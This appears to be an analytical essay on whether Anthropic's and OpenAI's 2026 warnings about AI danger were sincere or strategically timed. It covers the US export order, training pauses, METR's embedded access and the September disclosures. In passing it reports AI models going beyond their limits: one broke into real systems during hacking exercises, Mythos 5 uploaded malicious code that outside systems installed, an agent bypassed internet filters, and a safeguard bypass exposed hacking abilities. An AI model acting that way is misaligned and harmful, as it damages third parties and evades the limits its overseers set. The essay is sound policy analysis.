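According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government ordered it on 12 June 2026 to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two most powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order targeting foreign-national access* (2026) points out that the order didn't require a general shutdown, but Anthropic said it had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. The government lifted the controls 18 days later, on 30 June.

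A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), but the government did not publish or explain it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) suggests that the department most likely relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That law lets the department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for exports that might help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. The department had sent such letters to chip exporters fairly regularly, but never one this broad.

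The order came at a bad time for Anthropic, which had confidentially filed for a stock market listing earlier that month. Kahn (2026) wrote in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it* that investors might now doubt whether the company could stay at the front of the field. Business customers might also hesitate to depend on a model that the government could switch off. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* reports that this worry extended to OpenAI and Google, so Anthropic wasn't the only company affected. The order also saved Anthropic a little money, because it cut short a two-week period in which subscribers could use the expensive new models at no extra charge.

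People disagreed about why the government acted, and the reason matters for the capture theory.

Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and reach the hacking abilities of Mythos, the model underneath. If so, the order penalised the company for a flaw in its product and is nearly useless as evidence about why it publishes warnings. The company's defence is better evidence. In June, Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow and that the same method would draw similar capabilities out of other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In April, it had said that Mythos was too dangerous to release broadly. The two statements don't contradict each other, since the later one concerned a single bypass, but the company stressed the danger when explaining its own precautions and played it down when the government acted on it. Yew and Judge describe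 the same habit in how developers talk about safety tests.

Others blamed politics for the June order. In February President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models because the Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose and the company insisted on excluding autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. By early March the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label the company challenged in court. Dean Ball, a policy expert who had briefly served in the administration, couldn't tell whether the June order was an attack on Anthropic in particular or "extreme national-security hawkery". If officials were punishing the company, they would probably have found another reason to do so even if it had never published anything about hacking. It would also be hard to believe, if they were punishing it, that Anthropic was winning over federal regulators,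 though it could still have been courting Congress and the states.

A third group thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher quoted by Kahn, wrote of the company's warnings, "They wrote the legal predicate themselves and called it a brand." If he is right, the disclosures harmed Anthropic, but that harm doesn't show they were sincere. Girnus was accusing the company of careless advertising, which can lose a company a lot of money even when it is insincere.

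Anthropic could have expected some trouble when it announced Mythos Preview, but it could hardly have expected the order. It made the announcement in April, about a month after the Pentagon's designation, when it knew that powerful officials disliked the company. But until the order, the administration had promised to leave AI exports alone. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding, and outside experts reacted with disbelief.

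The order did not advance the goal that LeCun attributed to Anthropic. It restricted one American company and left its rivals' models on sale. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told Axios that fear of another shutdown was "a big advantage to open models", which nobody can switch off. We can't infer Anthropic's intent from the damage, because a deliberate plan could also have failed, but anyone who thinks the warnings were a clever scheme has to explain why it turned out so badly.

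Anthropic's behaviour after June is better evidence, because by then it knew what the government might do. On 30 July it told the public that Claude had broken into three organisations, although it had reason to fear another order and Google, in a similar position, kept quiet. This evidence is weakened by the fact that outsiders already knew about the incidents and could have exposed them. Anthropic also tried to limit the damage that future warnings would do to it. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that, about a week before the order, Anthropic argued that governments and developers should be able to slow or briefly halt work on the most advanced models if necessary. In its response to the order, it still wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set by statute. The draft bill it showed to Congress in October would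 have made blocking a model much harder.

### Pauses, a shelved model and investigations

No regulator ordered the other large sacrifices of 2026, but most of them followed an incident that outsiders already knew about or soon would.

| Cost | Who decided | What came first | What the company could recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview kept from general sale, April | Anthropic | Its own tests | Much of it, by selling Fable 5 later |
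| Export order, June | Commerce Department | A reported bypass and a long political dispute | Access, after 18 days; perhaps not all its customers' confidence |
| Halt to cyber evaluations, July | Anthropic | OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face | Most of it, since the work was only delayed |
| Pause in some training, August | OpenAI | The Hugging Face intrusion | Most of it |
| Wider pause, September | OpenAI | Further incidents with its agents | Depends on how long it lasts |
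| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved, September | OpenAI | Poor results in internal tests | Nothing for sales lost to rivals in the meantime |
| Senate inquiry, September | Senator Hawley | The Hugging Face intrusion | Nothing for legal costs |
| METR's right to publish, October | Anthropic | Reports that developers wanted control over reviews | It could end the access, but couldn't withdraw published findings |

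OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks. *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company delayed its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause of several weeks in its riskier training environments. OpenAI went further in late September, when it said it would pause most remaining work involving tools with its most capable models. The Press Trust of India traced the decision to an agent that had bypassed internet filters on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government sites over the summer.

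These pauses show that the companies took the accidents seriously. They are much weaker evidence of why the companies disclosed the accidents, because the accidents led to the pauses whether or not anyone was told. A company with no interest in catastrophic risk might also stop training software that had just broken into someone else's servers, if only on legal advice. The pauses are some evidence against the idea that developers publicise danger to win milder rules, since a company doing that would prefer less disruptive safeguards. But losing two weeks of training would be a small sacrifice if it helped persuade Congress that a compulsory shutdown law is unnecessary.

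The shelved release is more persuasive. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in tests. OpenAI could foresee that it would lose sales and its rivals wouldn't, so the decision is evidence that its managers believed their own test results. If the news leaked, the evidence is stronger, because a company wouldn't give up sales to impress people it hoped wouldn't find out. By then, though, OpenAI was also facing a Senate inquiry, and releasing a model it knew to be unreliable could have harmed it more than waiting.

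No such scandal prompted Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview in April. The company limited sales to a selected group, and it must have known this would cost it revenue. The sacrifice was smaller than it looks if the model was as expensive to run as its successors, and the exclusivity may have made customers want the model more. That would be Altman's "fear-based marketing", and the restricted release alone can't rule it out.

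It is hard to tell whether disclosure exposes a company to more investigations or lawsuits than silence would. On 30 September, an official at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer and competition law, confirmed an inquiry into several AI developers. But Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI admitted its role at Hugging Face, so the admission can't have caused it. Hawley's inquiry did follow the admission, but Hugging Face had already gone to the police, and OpenAI's silence might have led to a worse inquiry. Victims can also sue without a public admission, though one gives their lawyers something to quote.

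### Letting METR publish

On 15 October Anthropic gave six employees of METR, the organisation that had investigated the Hugging Face intrusion, office space, company computers and access to internal systems. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and safety practices. It can demand narrow redactions, which METR may object to publicly without revealing the redacted material. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* adds that METR doesn't need prior approval to publish. The six employees can't access customer data, legally privileged documents or details of the models' design.

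This is a better signal than most because Anthropic knew in advance that METR might embarrass it, bears that risk alone as long as its rivals don't follow, and can't withdraw a finding once METR has published it. But Anthropic didn't offer these terms straight away. Reuters reported earlier the same week that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and a source said Anthropic had only recently become more flexible. It still uses stricter terms for some evaluators, such as SecureBio, which reviews its work on biological and chemical weapons and needs permission to publish.

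Anthropic may also expect to benefit. In its June framework, it asked for a law requiring every large developer to admit an independent evaluator, and a company that already has one could comply at little cost.

METR's website lists two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report, dated 20 October and 5 November. The second examined how much AI is speeding up AI research. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that development there was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't judge how convincing the conclusion is. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said publishing that evidence would have helped competitors.

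The researchers must have started by about 20 August, some eight weeks before Anthropic announced the October agreement, so it would be unfair to treat this as a breach of that agreement. But the redactions show that a right to publish can be weaker than it sounds. Mother Jones also notes that METR's access still depends on company policy. A reliable record of when Anthropic learned of each incident would be the most useful thing METR could publish for judging motive.

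### Scott Alexander's case against a corporate plot

On the day Anthropic announced the METR agreement, the essayist Scott Alexander published *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), a defence of the companies' sincerity that doesn't rely on any one cost. He responds to three suspicions about the industry's warnings of catastrophe: that they are advertising, that they distract people from nearer harms such as plagiarism, and that they are a bid for rules that would leave AI to a few well-connected companies. He calls all three "clearly false", arguing that experts outside the big companies are just as worried, that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb".

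His main evidence about expert opinion is a survey by Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group. He reports that they surveyed 1,580 researchers, that over half saw at least a 10 per cent chance of AI causing human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, and that 72 per cent wanted more priority for safety research. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the results, gives matching figures. The "over half" was 51 per cent of the 1,489 people who answered the question about extinction or disempowerment. The median answer to the standard version of that question was 10 per cent, so the majority depends on people who answered exactly 10 per cent.

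Only about a tenth of the 19,874 people invited to the newer survey replied, and worried researchers may have been more likely to do so. Korzekwa and the other researchers checked for this in the 2023 edition and found that most groups responded at similar rates. That is reassuring, but people within a group can still differ in how worried they are. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised how the 2023 edition framed the extinction question. Wording certainly affected other answers in the newer survey. Researchers gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2042, but gave the same chance of every occupation being automated only by 2098.

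The survey shows that serious worry is common well beyond the companies. It doesn't show that outsiders are "just as" worried, because that requires a comparison with company staff, and the researchers who ran the survey think it probably under-represents people at the leading developers. Alexander's examples of independent experts also need some care, because some have ties to those developers. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, worked at Google until he left in 2023 to warn about AI. Mother Jones reports that Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021, now sits on its board.

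The answers don't rule out the distraction theory either. In the same survey, 83 per cent of researchers considered AI-assisted false information a substantial or extreme concern, but only 46 per cent said so of a powerful AI with badly set goals. A company that talked mainly about runaway AI would be emphasising something that independent researchers worry about less. Warnings about hacking are closer to expert opinion. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025, and they placed weapons and cyberattacks among the five risks likely to do the most severe harm within five years. They also included competitive pressure and the concentration of power, which are close to what the companies' critics fear.

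Alexander's second argument is stronger. He links to a 62-page discussion from October 2013 in which Amodei debated how to deal with the dangers of superintelligence. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI existed then, and Amodei didn't work in the technology industry. In a 2017 podcast, when he worked at OpenAI and hadn't yet founded Anthropic, Amodei said he feared an arms race between developers and hoped they could cooperate. He therefore can't have invented the worry in 2025 to help Anthropic, which rules out the crudest version of the accusation, at least against him.

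Amodei's long-held fear of AI doesn't rule out strategic timing. Someone who has believed for 13 years that AI may kill everyone has more reason than a cynic to publish a warning the week before a vote, because he thinks the vote could save lives. In the same podcast, Amodei said that his team was also considering how to work with policymakers, so he has been interested in influencing policy for nearly as long as he has feared AI. Old beliefs about superintelligence also aren't evidence for a new claim about hacking. Amodei could be sincere about extinction, and his company could still have overstated how many severe flaws Mythos had found.

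The export order and public opinion both support the remaining argument, that the plots would be foolish. *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, by thezvi, quotes a poll in which nearly eight in ten Americans wanted to slow or stop AI development, and it would be odd for a company to encourage that view before selling its shares. But companies do misjudge such things, and the argument is much stronger for warnings of extinction than for the average threat report. A bank that reads about AI-assisted break-ins may well buy an AI model to defend itself. Alexander also leaves out the motive that best fits Anthropic's October draft bill, which is that a company could sensibly offer milder rules to head off strict ones.

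### What employees can testify to

Some of the people who make these warnings have put their own money at risk. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, which Alexander says could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, probably giving up more. Both could foresee these costs and bore them alone, so their resignations are far better signals than anything the companies have done, but they signal what the two men believe, not what the companies believe. Coxon wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe" it might wipe out humanity before the decade is over. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that he also accused Anthropic and OpenAI of playing down the power of what they were building. If he is right, LeCun is wrong about which way the companies'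 statements are biased.

People who still work at the companies have said similar things. Evan Hubinger, who works on making Anthropic's models safe, wrote, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" In an interview with Palisade Research, a non-profit, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or more. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Nanda's colleague Mary Phuong, asked about marketing, encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because the laboratory pays her. Palisade admits that it found its interviewees through its own contacts and that too many of them come from safety teams. Only one of the first 12 interviews it published was with someone from Anthropic, a former employee.

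The newsletter writer thezvi argues that the companies, Anthropic especially, discourage their staff from talking about extinction, and that a company using the subject for marketing or regulatory capture would do the opposite. That is a fair point against a crude publicity campaign, but a careful campaign would also control who spoke and when, so the restrictions don't rule one out. Staff aren't always silent, either. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, by thezvi, reproduces a letter in which 1,224 employees asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it.

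Even a critic can accept all this testimony. Dossier's *AI Doomers Don’t Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It* concedes that most people who warn about AI are sincere, but still accuses them of wanting to be its permanent gatekeepers and accuses Anthropic of using the danger to promote its share sale. The piece offers no document showing that anyone planned this. The employees can't refute it either, because an alignment researcher knows what she believes about extinction but may not know why the press office chose a particular date for an announcement. The people who schedule announcements and meet legislators could say whether it was planned, but they are mostly absent from the interviews and resignation letters.

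## A full assessment of the warnings of September 2026

Between 8 and 12 September 2026, a researcher left Anthropic and publicly warned that AI could kill everyone, OpenAI asked Congress for binding safety rules, Anthropic published two accounts of hacking that involved its models, and Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down. Senators were drafting an AI safety bill at the time, and investors expected both companies to go public. A critic could easily cite these events as evidence of strategic timing.

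Only Anthropic's two accounts are disclosures about cyber capabilities. OpenAI's appeal and Amodei's essay are requests for policy, and a company may reasonably choose when to make a request. The accusation is that developers also choose when to release their evidence and how to word it.

### Who chose the dates

| Date | Event | Who chose the date |
|---|---|---|
| By 6 September | Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, calls for voluntary slowdowns | Pachocki or OpenAI |
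| 8 September | Jacob Coxon announces that he is leaving Anthropic | Coxon |
| 9 September | OpenAI asks for mandatory national rules and endorses four California bills | OpenAI |
| 9 or 10 September | Anthropic discloses a fourth intrusion by its models | Anthropic, while newspapers were pressing it about another matter |
| 10 September | Anthropic publishes its threat report | Anthropic |
| Same week | Governor Gavin Newsom signs SB 813 and AB 1405 | Newsom |
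| 10 to 16 September | Details of the Senate bill emerge, and its chances before the election fade | Senators and their staff |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes "We Must Pace the Frontier" | Amodei |
| 29 September | Senators report that their talks have stalled; President Trump and six executives sign a voluntary accord | Senators; the White House and the companies |

Sources differ by a day on two of these dates. OpenAI's appeal, Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), is dated 9 September, and Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) reported it the same day. A Malaysian newspaper reprinted the Reuters story on the 10th, which probably explains the later date. Amodei dated his essay only "September 2026". Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* places it on Saturday the 12th, local time, and Infobae's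 *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) discussed it the same day.

Coxon's announcement is the event Anthropic is least likely to have arranged. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) confirms that he posted it on Tuesday 8 September, and Forlini (2026) reported more than 150 million views two days later. According to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), he left two months before any of his shares would have vested. Someone helping with a publicity stunt would presumably have kept the shares. But Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads an AI safety advocacy group, told the Associated Press that he had counselled Coxon beforehand. Congress was also about to return from recess. Critics should ask advocates about their timing too, although nothing suggests that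 either man chose the day with Congress in mind.

The Senate bill came from Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune, the Republican majority leader. LaCasse reported that Coxon's resignation had largely motivated it. The resignation can't have been the only cause, because developers and advocacy groups were already commenting on a draft two days later (Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). The senators might introduce the bill the following week. The companies therefore had good reason to speak when they did, but September had so many policy events that almost any date would have coincided with one.

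OpenAI's appeal was strategically timed by any sensible definition, and a critic hardly needs to count matches to show it. Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, wrote that Congress should act before it adjourned and that the "AI policy window is open, for now. We intend to use it." LaCasse reports that OpenAI emailed congressional offices the same day. But OpenAI did this openly and was making a request, so the appeal is weak evidence of how the company times its incident reports.

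Anthropic made no such admission. The closest it came was in its chief executive's essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which supported its list of dangers with links to the threat report from two days earlier and to the company's 31 August post about its security failures. Anthropic had also written, in its account of the fourth intrusion, that it supported "a coordinated, verifiable approach to pacing frontier AI development", which Amodei was about to propose. Whoever approved that sentence probably knew the essay was coming.

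A critic could conclude that Anthropic released the evidence to prepare readers for the request. But Amodei would have cited the newest evidence anyway, and a company that had decided to support a slowdown might say so in everything it published that week. To choose between these explanations, we would need to know when Anthropic's staff finished the two reports and when the company scheduled the essay.

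### What Anthropic disclosed

The fourth intrusion happened in January 2026, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into real systems during a hacking exercise. Anthropic missed it in July because its search overlooked some test runs that had internet access. Staff found those runs in August while collecting records for METR. They then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic therefore told the public between nine days and six weeks after finding the runs. This gave it some choice of date, though the second search must have taken part of that time.

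Press coverage may also have influenced the date of Anthropic's announcement. A day earlier, the Financial Times had reported that Anthropic withheld its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.1, from the UK's AI Security Institute (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). Anthropic might have brought the announcement forward to draw attention away from that report, but a day wasn't long enough to run the experiments Anthropic described.

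Those experiments led Anthropic to retract part of its July account, which had called the first three intrusions closer to operational failures and said that Claude seemed to think the real systems were part of a simulation. In September, Anthropic wrote that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards that conclusion despite considerable evidence against it. In the worst case, Mythos 5 uploaded malicious code to a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. When Anthropic replayed parts of that run with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the task, it took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time.

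The retraction gives some grounds for suspicion, because it moved the blame from Anthropic's test settings to its model, and a reckless model is a better argument for slowing down than a badly configured test. But the new account was also commercially worse for Anthropic, since customers buy the model and not the test settings. The company also admitted that its pre-release checks had not revealed the problem, and it published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could dispute its interpretation. The July version was already alarming and nobody had forced Anthropic to correct it, so a sincere company would be more likely to do this than one that only wanted to frighten legislators.

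Anthropic's threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), is easier to check than the espionage report of November 2025. It names pieces of malware and includes the indicators of compromise that security specialists had found missing from the earlier report. It describes a Russian-speaking operator who targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and connects the case to public reporting on a known Russian group. It also notes that Microsoft had described the same method of theft in July.

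Two parts of the report suit Anthropic's interests. The company wrote that none of the misuse involved its Fable or Mythos models, apart from one case of distillation. That would reassure customers, and it might reassure the officials who had blocked access to two of those models in June. The company also accused Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, of copying Claude, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). Anthropic had asked the government for help against such copying.

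The ten-month gap since the previous threat report is twice as long as any earlier gap in the series, which began in March 2025. Anthropic may have waited for a moment when the report could influence regulation, or it may have needed longer because the report covers seven kinds of misuse, including surveillance, biological research and conventional weapons.

### How far OpenAI changed its position

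In August 2025 Lehane wrote to Newsom about SB 53. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) argued that California should treat developers that followed certain federal or international frameworks as complying with state rules. In September 2026 he endorsed four more California bills.

SB 813 creates a system for designating independent organisations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 sets standards for AI auditors. The other two bills concern children's use of companion chatbots and the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Lehane admitted that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of the four bills, and said it had reconsidered because of a recent jump in what its models could do.

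Coxon's resignation the day before can't explain this change, which had begun months earlier. In May 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both testified for Illinois's SB 315, which requires independent audits, according to Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026). In July, Lehane's *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026) praised "reverse federalism", in which states agree on common safeguards while the federal government works towards a national standard. Two days before Coxon's post, Sloan's *Pacing consensus* (2026) quoted Pachocki as doubting that any laboratory could responsibly keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

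OpenAI also risked little by endorsing the bills. All four had already passed the legislature, so the company could influence only whether the governor signed them. LaCasse reported within days that Newsom had signed SB 813 and AB 1405. California doesn't have to designate the assessors until January 2028 or set up the register of auditors until January 2029. Still, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 two years earlier, so OpenAI couldn't have been sure he would sign these bills.

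Lehane overstated OpenAI's record when he listed SB 53 among the laws the company "has supported", since in 2025 it had said only that it could accept the bill.

One of his requests would have been inconvenient for OpenAI. He wanted developers to give prompt written notice to anyone whose systems their models enter without permission during development or testing, as OpenAI's own models had entered Hugging Face's. But developers would not have to tell the public, so the requirement would not have prevented a silence like Google's.

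Lehane also wrote that frontier safety rules should not become "open-weights policy by another name" and should exempt start-ups. That is the opposite of what LeCun accused the large developers of wanting. Lehane requested tests, independent assessments and incident reports, and did not mention licences or liability. These requests are much milder than the licensing agency that Altman proposed in 2023.

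### The case against the companies

On 27 September the Associated Press published an analysis by Garance Burke of what the companies stood to gain. Journalists also choose how to frame the issue, and the wording of the analysis varied between outlets. In ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), Burke wrote that the companies were turning the conversation towards "unproven threats", whereas the Los Angeles Times version has "potential threats".

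Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, told Burke that the calls for caution seemed designed to please investors before the share sales and to prepare for a change of power in the midterm elections. He argued that by presenting themselves as the safest choice, the largest developers can attract the capital and computing power that smaller competitors need. This would raise rivals' costs without requiring a law.

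*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) gives a better reason for suspicion, which is that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down and was preparing to sell shares while telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. A limit on the pace of improvement would help whoever was ahead when it began. Karpf's point holds even if Amodei's concern is genuine, because the question is whether the industry should police itself. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, applied the same logic to countries, calling the proposal an attempt to hold China back.

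Altman agreed with Amodei and promised to admit evaluators too, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI was further behind, wrote "Dario is right", according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Rivals would presumably have objected if they had thought the plan would trap them behind Anthropic, but the replies took almost no effort to write, so they weaken Karpf's argument only a little. The problem for Rolfes's theory is that AI-related shares fell around the world on the Monday after the leaders called for a slowdown, as Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported. One day's prices don't prove much, but a company trying to please investors would have hoped for a rise.

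Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, suspects the warnings are a distraction. She told Burke that talk of extinction draws attention away from risks that already exist, such as military systems that are killing people now. Burke added uncontrolled hacking and mass surveillance as neglected subjects. Anthropic had published reports on both that same week, so Shoker's explanation fits the company poorly on those subjects. It fits better on military use, because Anthropic's threat report covers weapons work by people who broke its rules, not what armed forces do with AI they are allowed to use.

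Conrad Stosz once led the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal agency that tests AI models. He pointed out that the companies were promising to write their own auditing terms and pick their own evaluators instead of asking for more oversight from that agency. Amodei's essay supports him. Infobae reports that Amodei compared his embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks don't choose their supervisors. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos 5.1 from the British institute also supports him, since the company announced an agreement with METR one day after the decision became public.

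Stosz is less accurate about OpenAI's requests to legislators. Lehane wrote that OpenAI would prefer Congress to require independent assessments, with policymakers setting the assessors' qualifications. SB 813 lets a state agency decide who is qualified. Stosz works for Transluce, an evaluator that has tested models for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Stricter rules might bring Transluce work, but his criticism might lose it some, so I would not discount his view much for self-interest.

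Kokotajlo made the most serious charge when he told Burke that all the talk was a way to "dissipate and redirect this political will that has built up". Coxon's post had alarmed millions of people, and Amodei answered it with a plan. Anthropic would take the first step, admitting evaluators, on its own, but the slowdown depended on competitors, a government waiver of antitrust law and eventually authoritarian states. Someone who had wanted a halt on Tuesday could feel by Saturday that the industry was dealing with the problem.

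The evidence for the milder-rules explanation is mixed. OpenAI asked for a binding law that session, which would be odd if it were trying to weaken the political will to regulate. Pressure for legislation also kept growing during the autumn, though it might have grown faster if the companies had said nothing.

The companies' replies are accurate but don't answer the charge. Anthropic replied, as it usually does, that it has sought regulation for years. Amodei's essay links to his July 2023 Senate testimony, and his *Policy on the AI Exponential* made the case again three months before Coxon resigned. Anthropic therefore supported regulation well before its share sale, but it could still have timed its warnings strategically. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to the company's pause in training. OpenAI announced that pause about two weeks after Lehane's appeal and in response to an accident, so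 the pause isn't evidence of what the company intended on 9 September.

### What the companies asked for and what they got

Under the Senate draft, the commerce secretary could have demanded proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could have sent government auditors to test their models. Reuters also reported that companies could go to federal court to challenge a decision to block a model, and that the bill would stop states from enforcing some of their own AI laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described the same main provisions.

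*Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported on 11 September that negotiators disagreed about how far the bill should go. On the 14th Trump said existing powers were adequate, which suggested that he wouldn't sign a new law. On the 15th Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported no consensus in Congress. Everett and Gold (2026) judged on the 16th, in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that Congress had essentially run out of time before the election.

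A stricter proposal failed on the same day. Senator John Kennedy tried to fast-track a bill requiring an emergency "kill switch" in advanced models, but his fellow Republican Rand Paul objected, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul worried that the requirement would apply to search engines and medical software. Nothing in that account suggests that a developer was behind his objection.

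On 29 September, the day Everett and Gold reported that the Senate talks had stalled, Trump signed an accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and mostly about measures such as internal and external safety auditors.

| Request in September | Senate draft | White House accord | Early December |
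|---|---|---|---|
| Binding federal safety rules (OpenAI) | A duty to take reasonable precautions | Voluntary measures | No such law; several competing proposals |
| Independent evaluators (OpenAI and Anthropic) | Government auditors | Internal and external auditors | California has two new laws; METR works inside Anthropic |
| Prompt notice to victims of intrusions (OpenAI) | Not reported | Not reported | Mandatory incident reporting is a leading proposal in Congress |
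| An antitrust waiver so that rivals can agree on a pace (Anthropic) | Not reported | Not reported | Not among the leading proposals that AP lists |

The accord resembles what Anthropic and OpenAI had already offered to do voluntarily. It let all six companies, including Nvidia, whose chief executive had complained of excessive alarm about AI, take credit for safety without accepting a legal duty. Kokotajlo had feared this outcome. But Trump opposed new rules throughout the month, so the accord may have been the most that anyone could get from him.

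Small competitors don't seem to have lost much. The Illinois bill applied only to large developers, although a coalition of start-ups had called audits an "expensive requirement". Evaluators may be the clearest winners in California, because the state will now designate some of them and register AI auditors.

By December the politics had changed, mainly because of the election. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress. In one exit poll cited in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The question combined AI with data centres, so the result doesn't show how many people voted because of concerns about hacking or extinction.

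Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only weaker state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). That would give developers less relief from state rules than the Senate draft might have. If Anthropic's objections helped stall the September talks, as unnamed sources claimed, the company may have passed up a better deal than it will get from the new Congress.

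Lieu's bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not cover another intrusion like the one at Hugging Face. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) had proposed principles for legislation and listed steps that Anthropic was taking voluntarily. AP reported on 4 December that Congress still had no clear consensus on a bill or on whether federal rules should override state ones.

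### Scoring the six explanations

The percentages below estimate the probability that each explanation affected the date or wording of at least one document in the column. They are judgements based on the evidence above, and the ranges are wide because nobody has published the companies' internal plans. The percentages don't add up to 100 because the explanations can overlap.

| Explanation | Anthropic's two disclosures | OpenAI's appeal and Amodei's essay | Main reasons |
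|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere warning | 80–95% | 80–95% | Anthropic corrected its July account to its own cost; leaders of both companies had voiced similar fears before Coxon resigned |
| Rules that burden rivals | 5–20% | 15–35% | A speed limit would favour the leaders, but the requests exempt small firms and OpenAI defended open weights |
| Milder rules to forestall stricter ones | 10–30% | 40–70% | The companies offered evaluators first and did not ask for licences or liability, but OpenAI did ask for a binding law |
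| Advertising | 15–40% | 30–60% | Investors expected share sales, and the threat report reassured customers about the best models; AI shares fell after the calls to slow down |
| Distraction | 10–30% | 10–30% | The Financial Times story came a day before the fourth incident disclosure, but Anthropic also wrote about hacking and surveillance |
| Legal duty or imminent exposure | 35–65% | 5–20% | METR and the victims would know about the fourth intrusion; nobody was about to expose the contents of the other documents |

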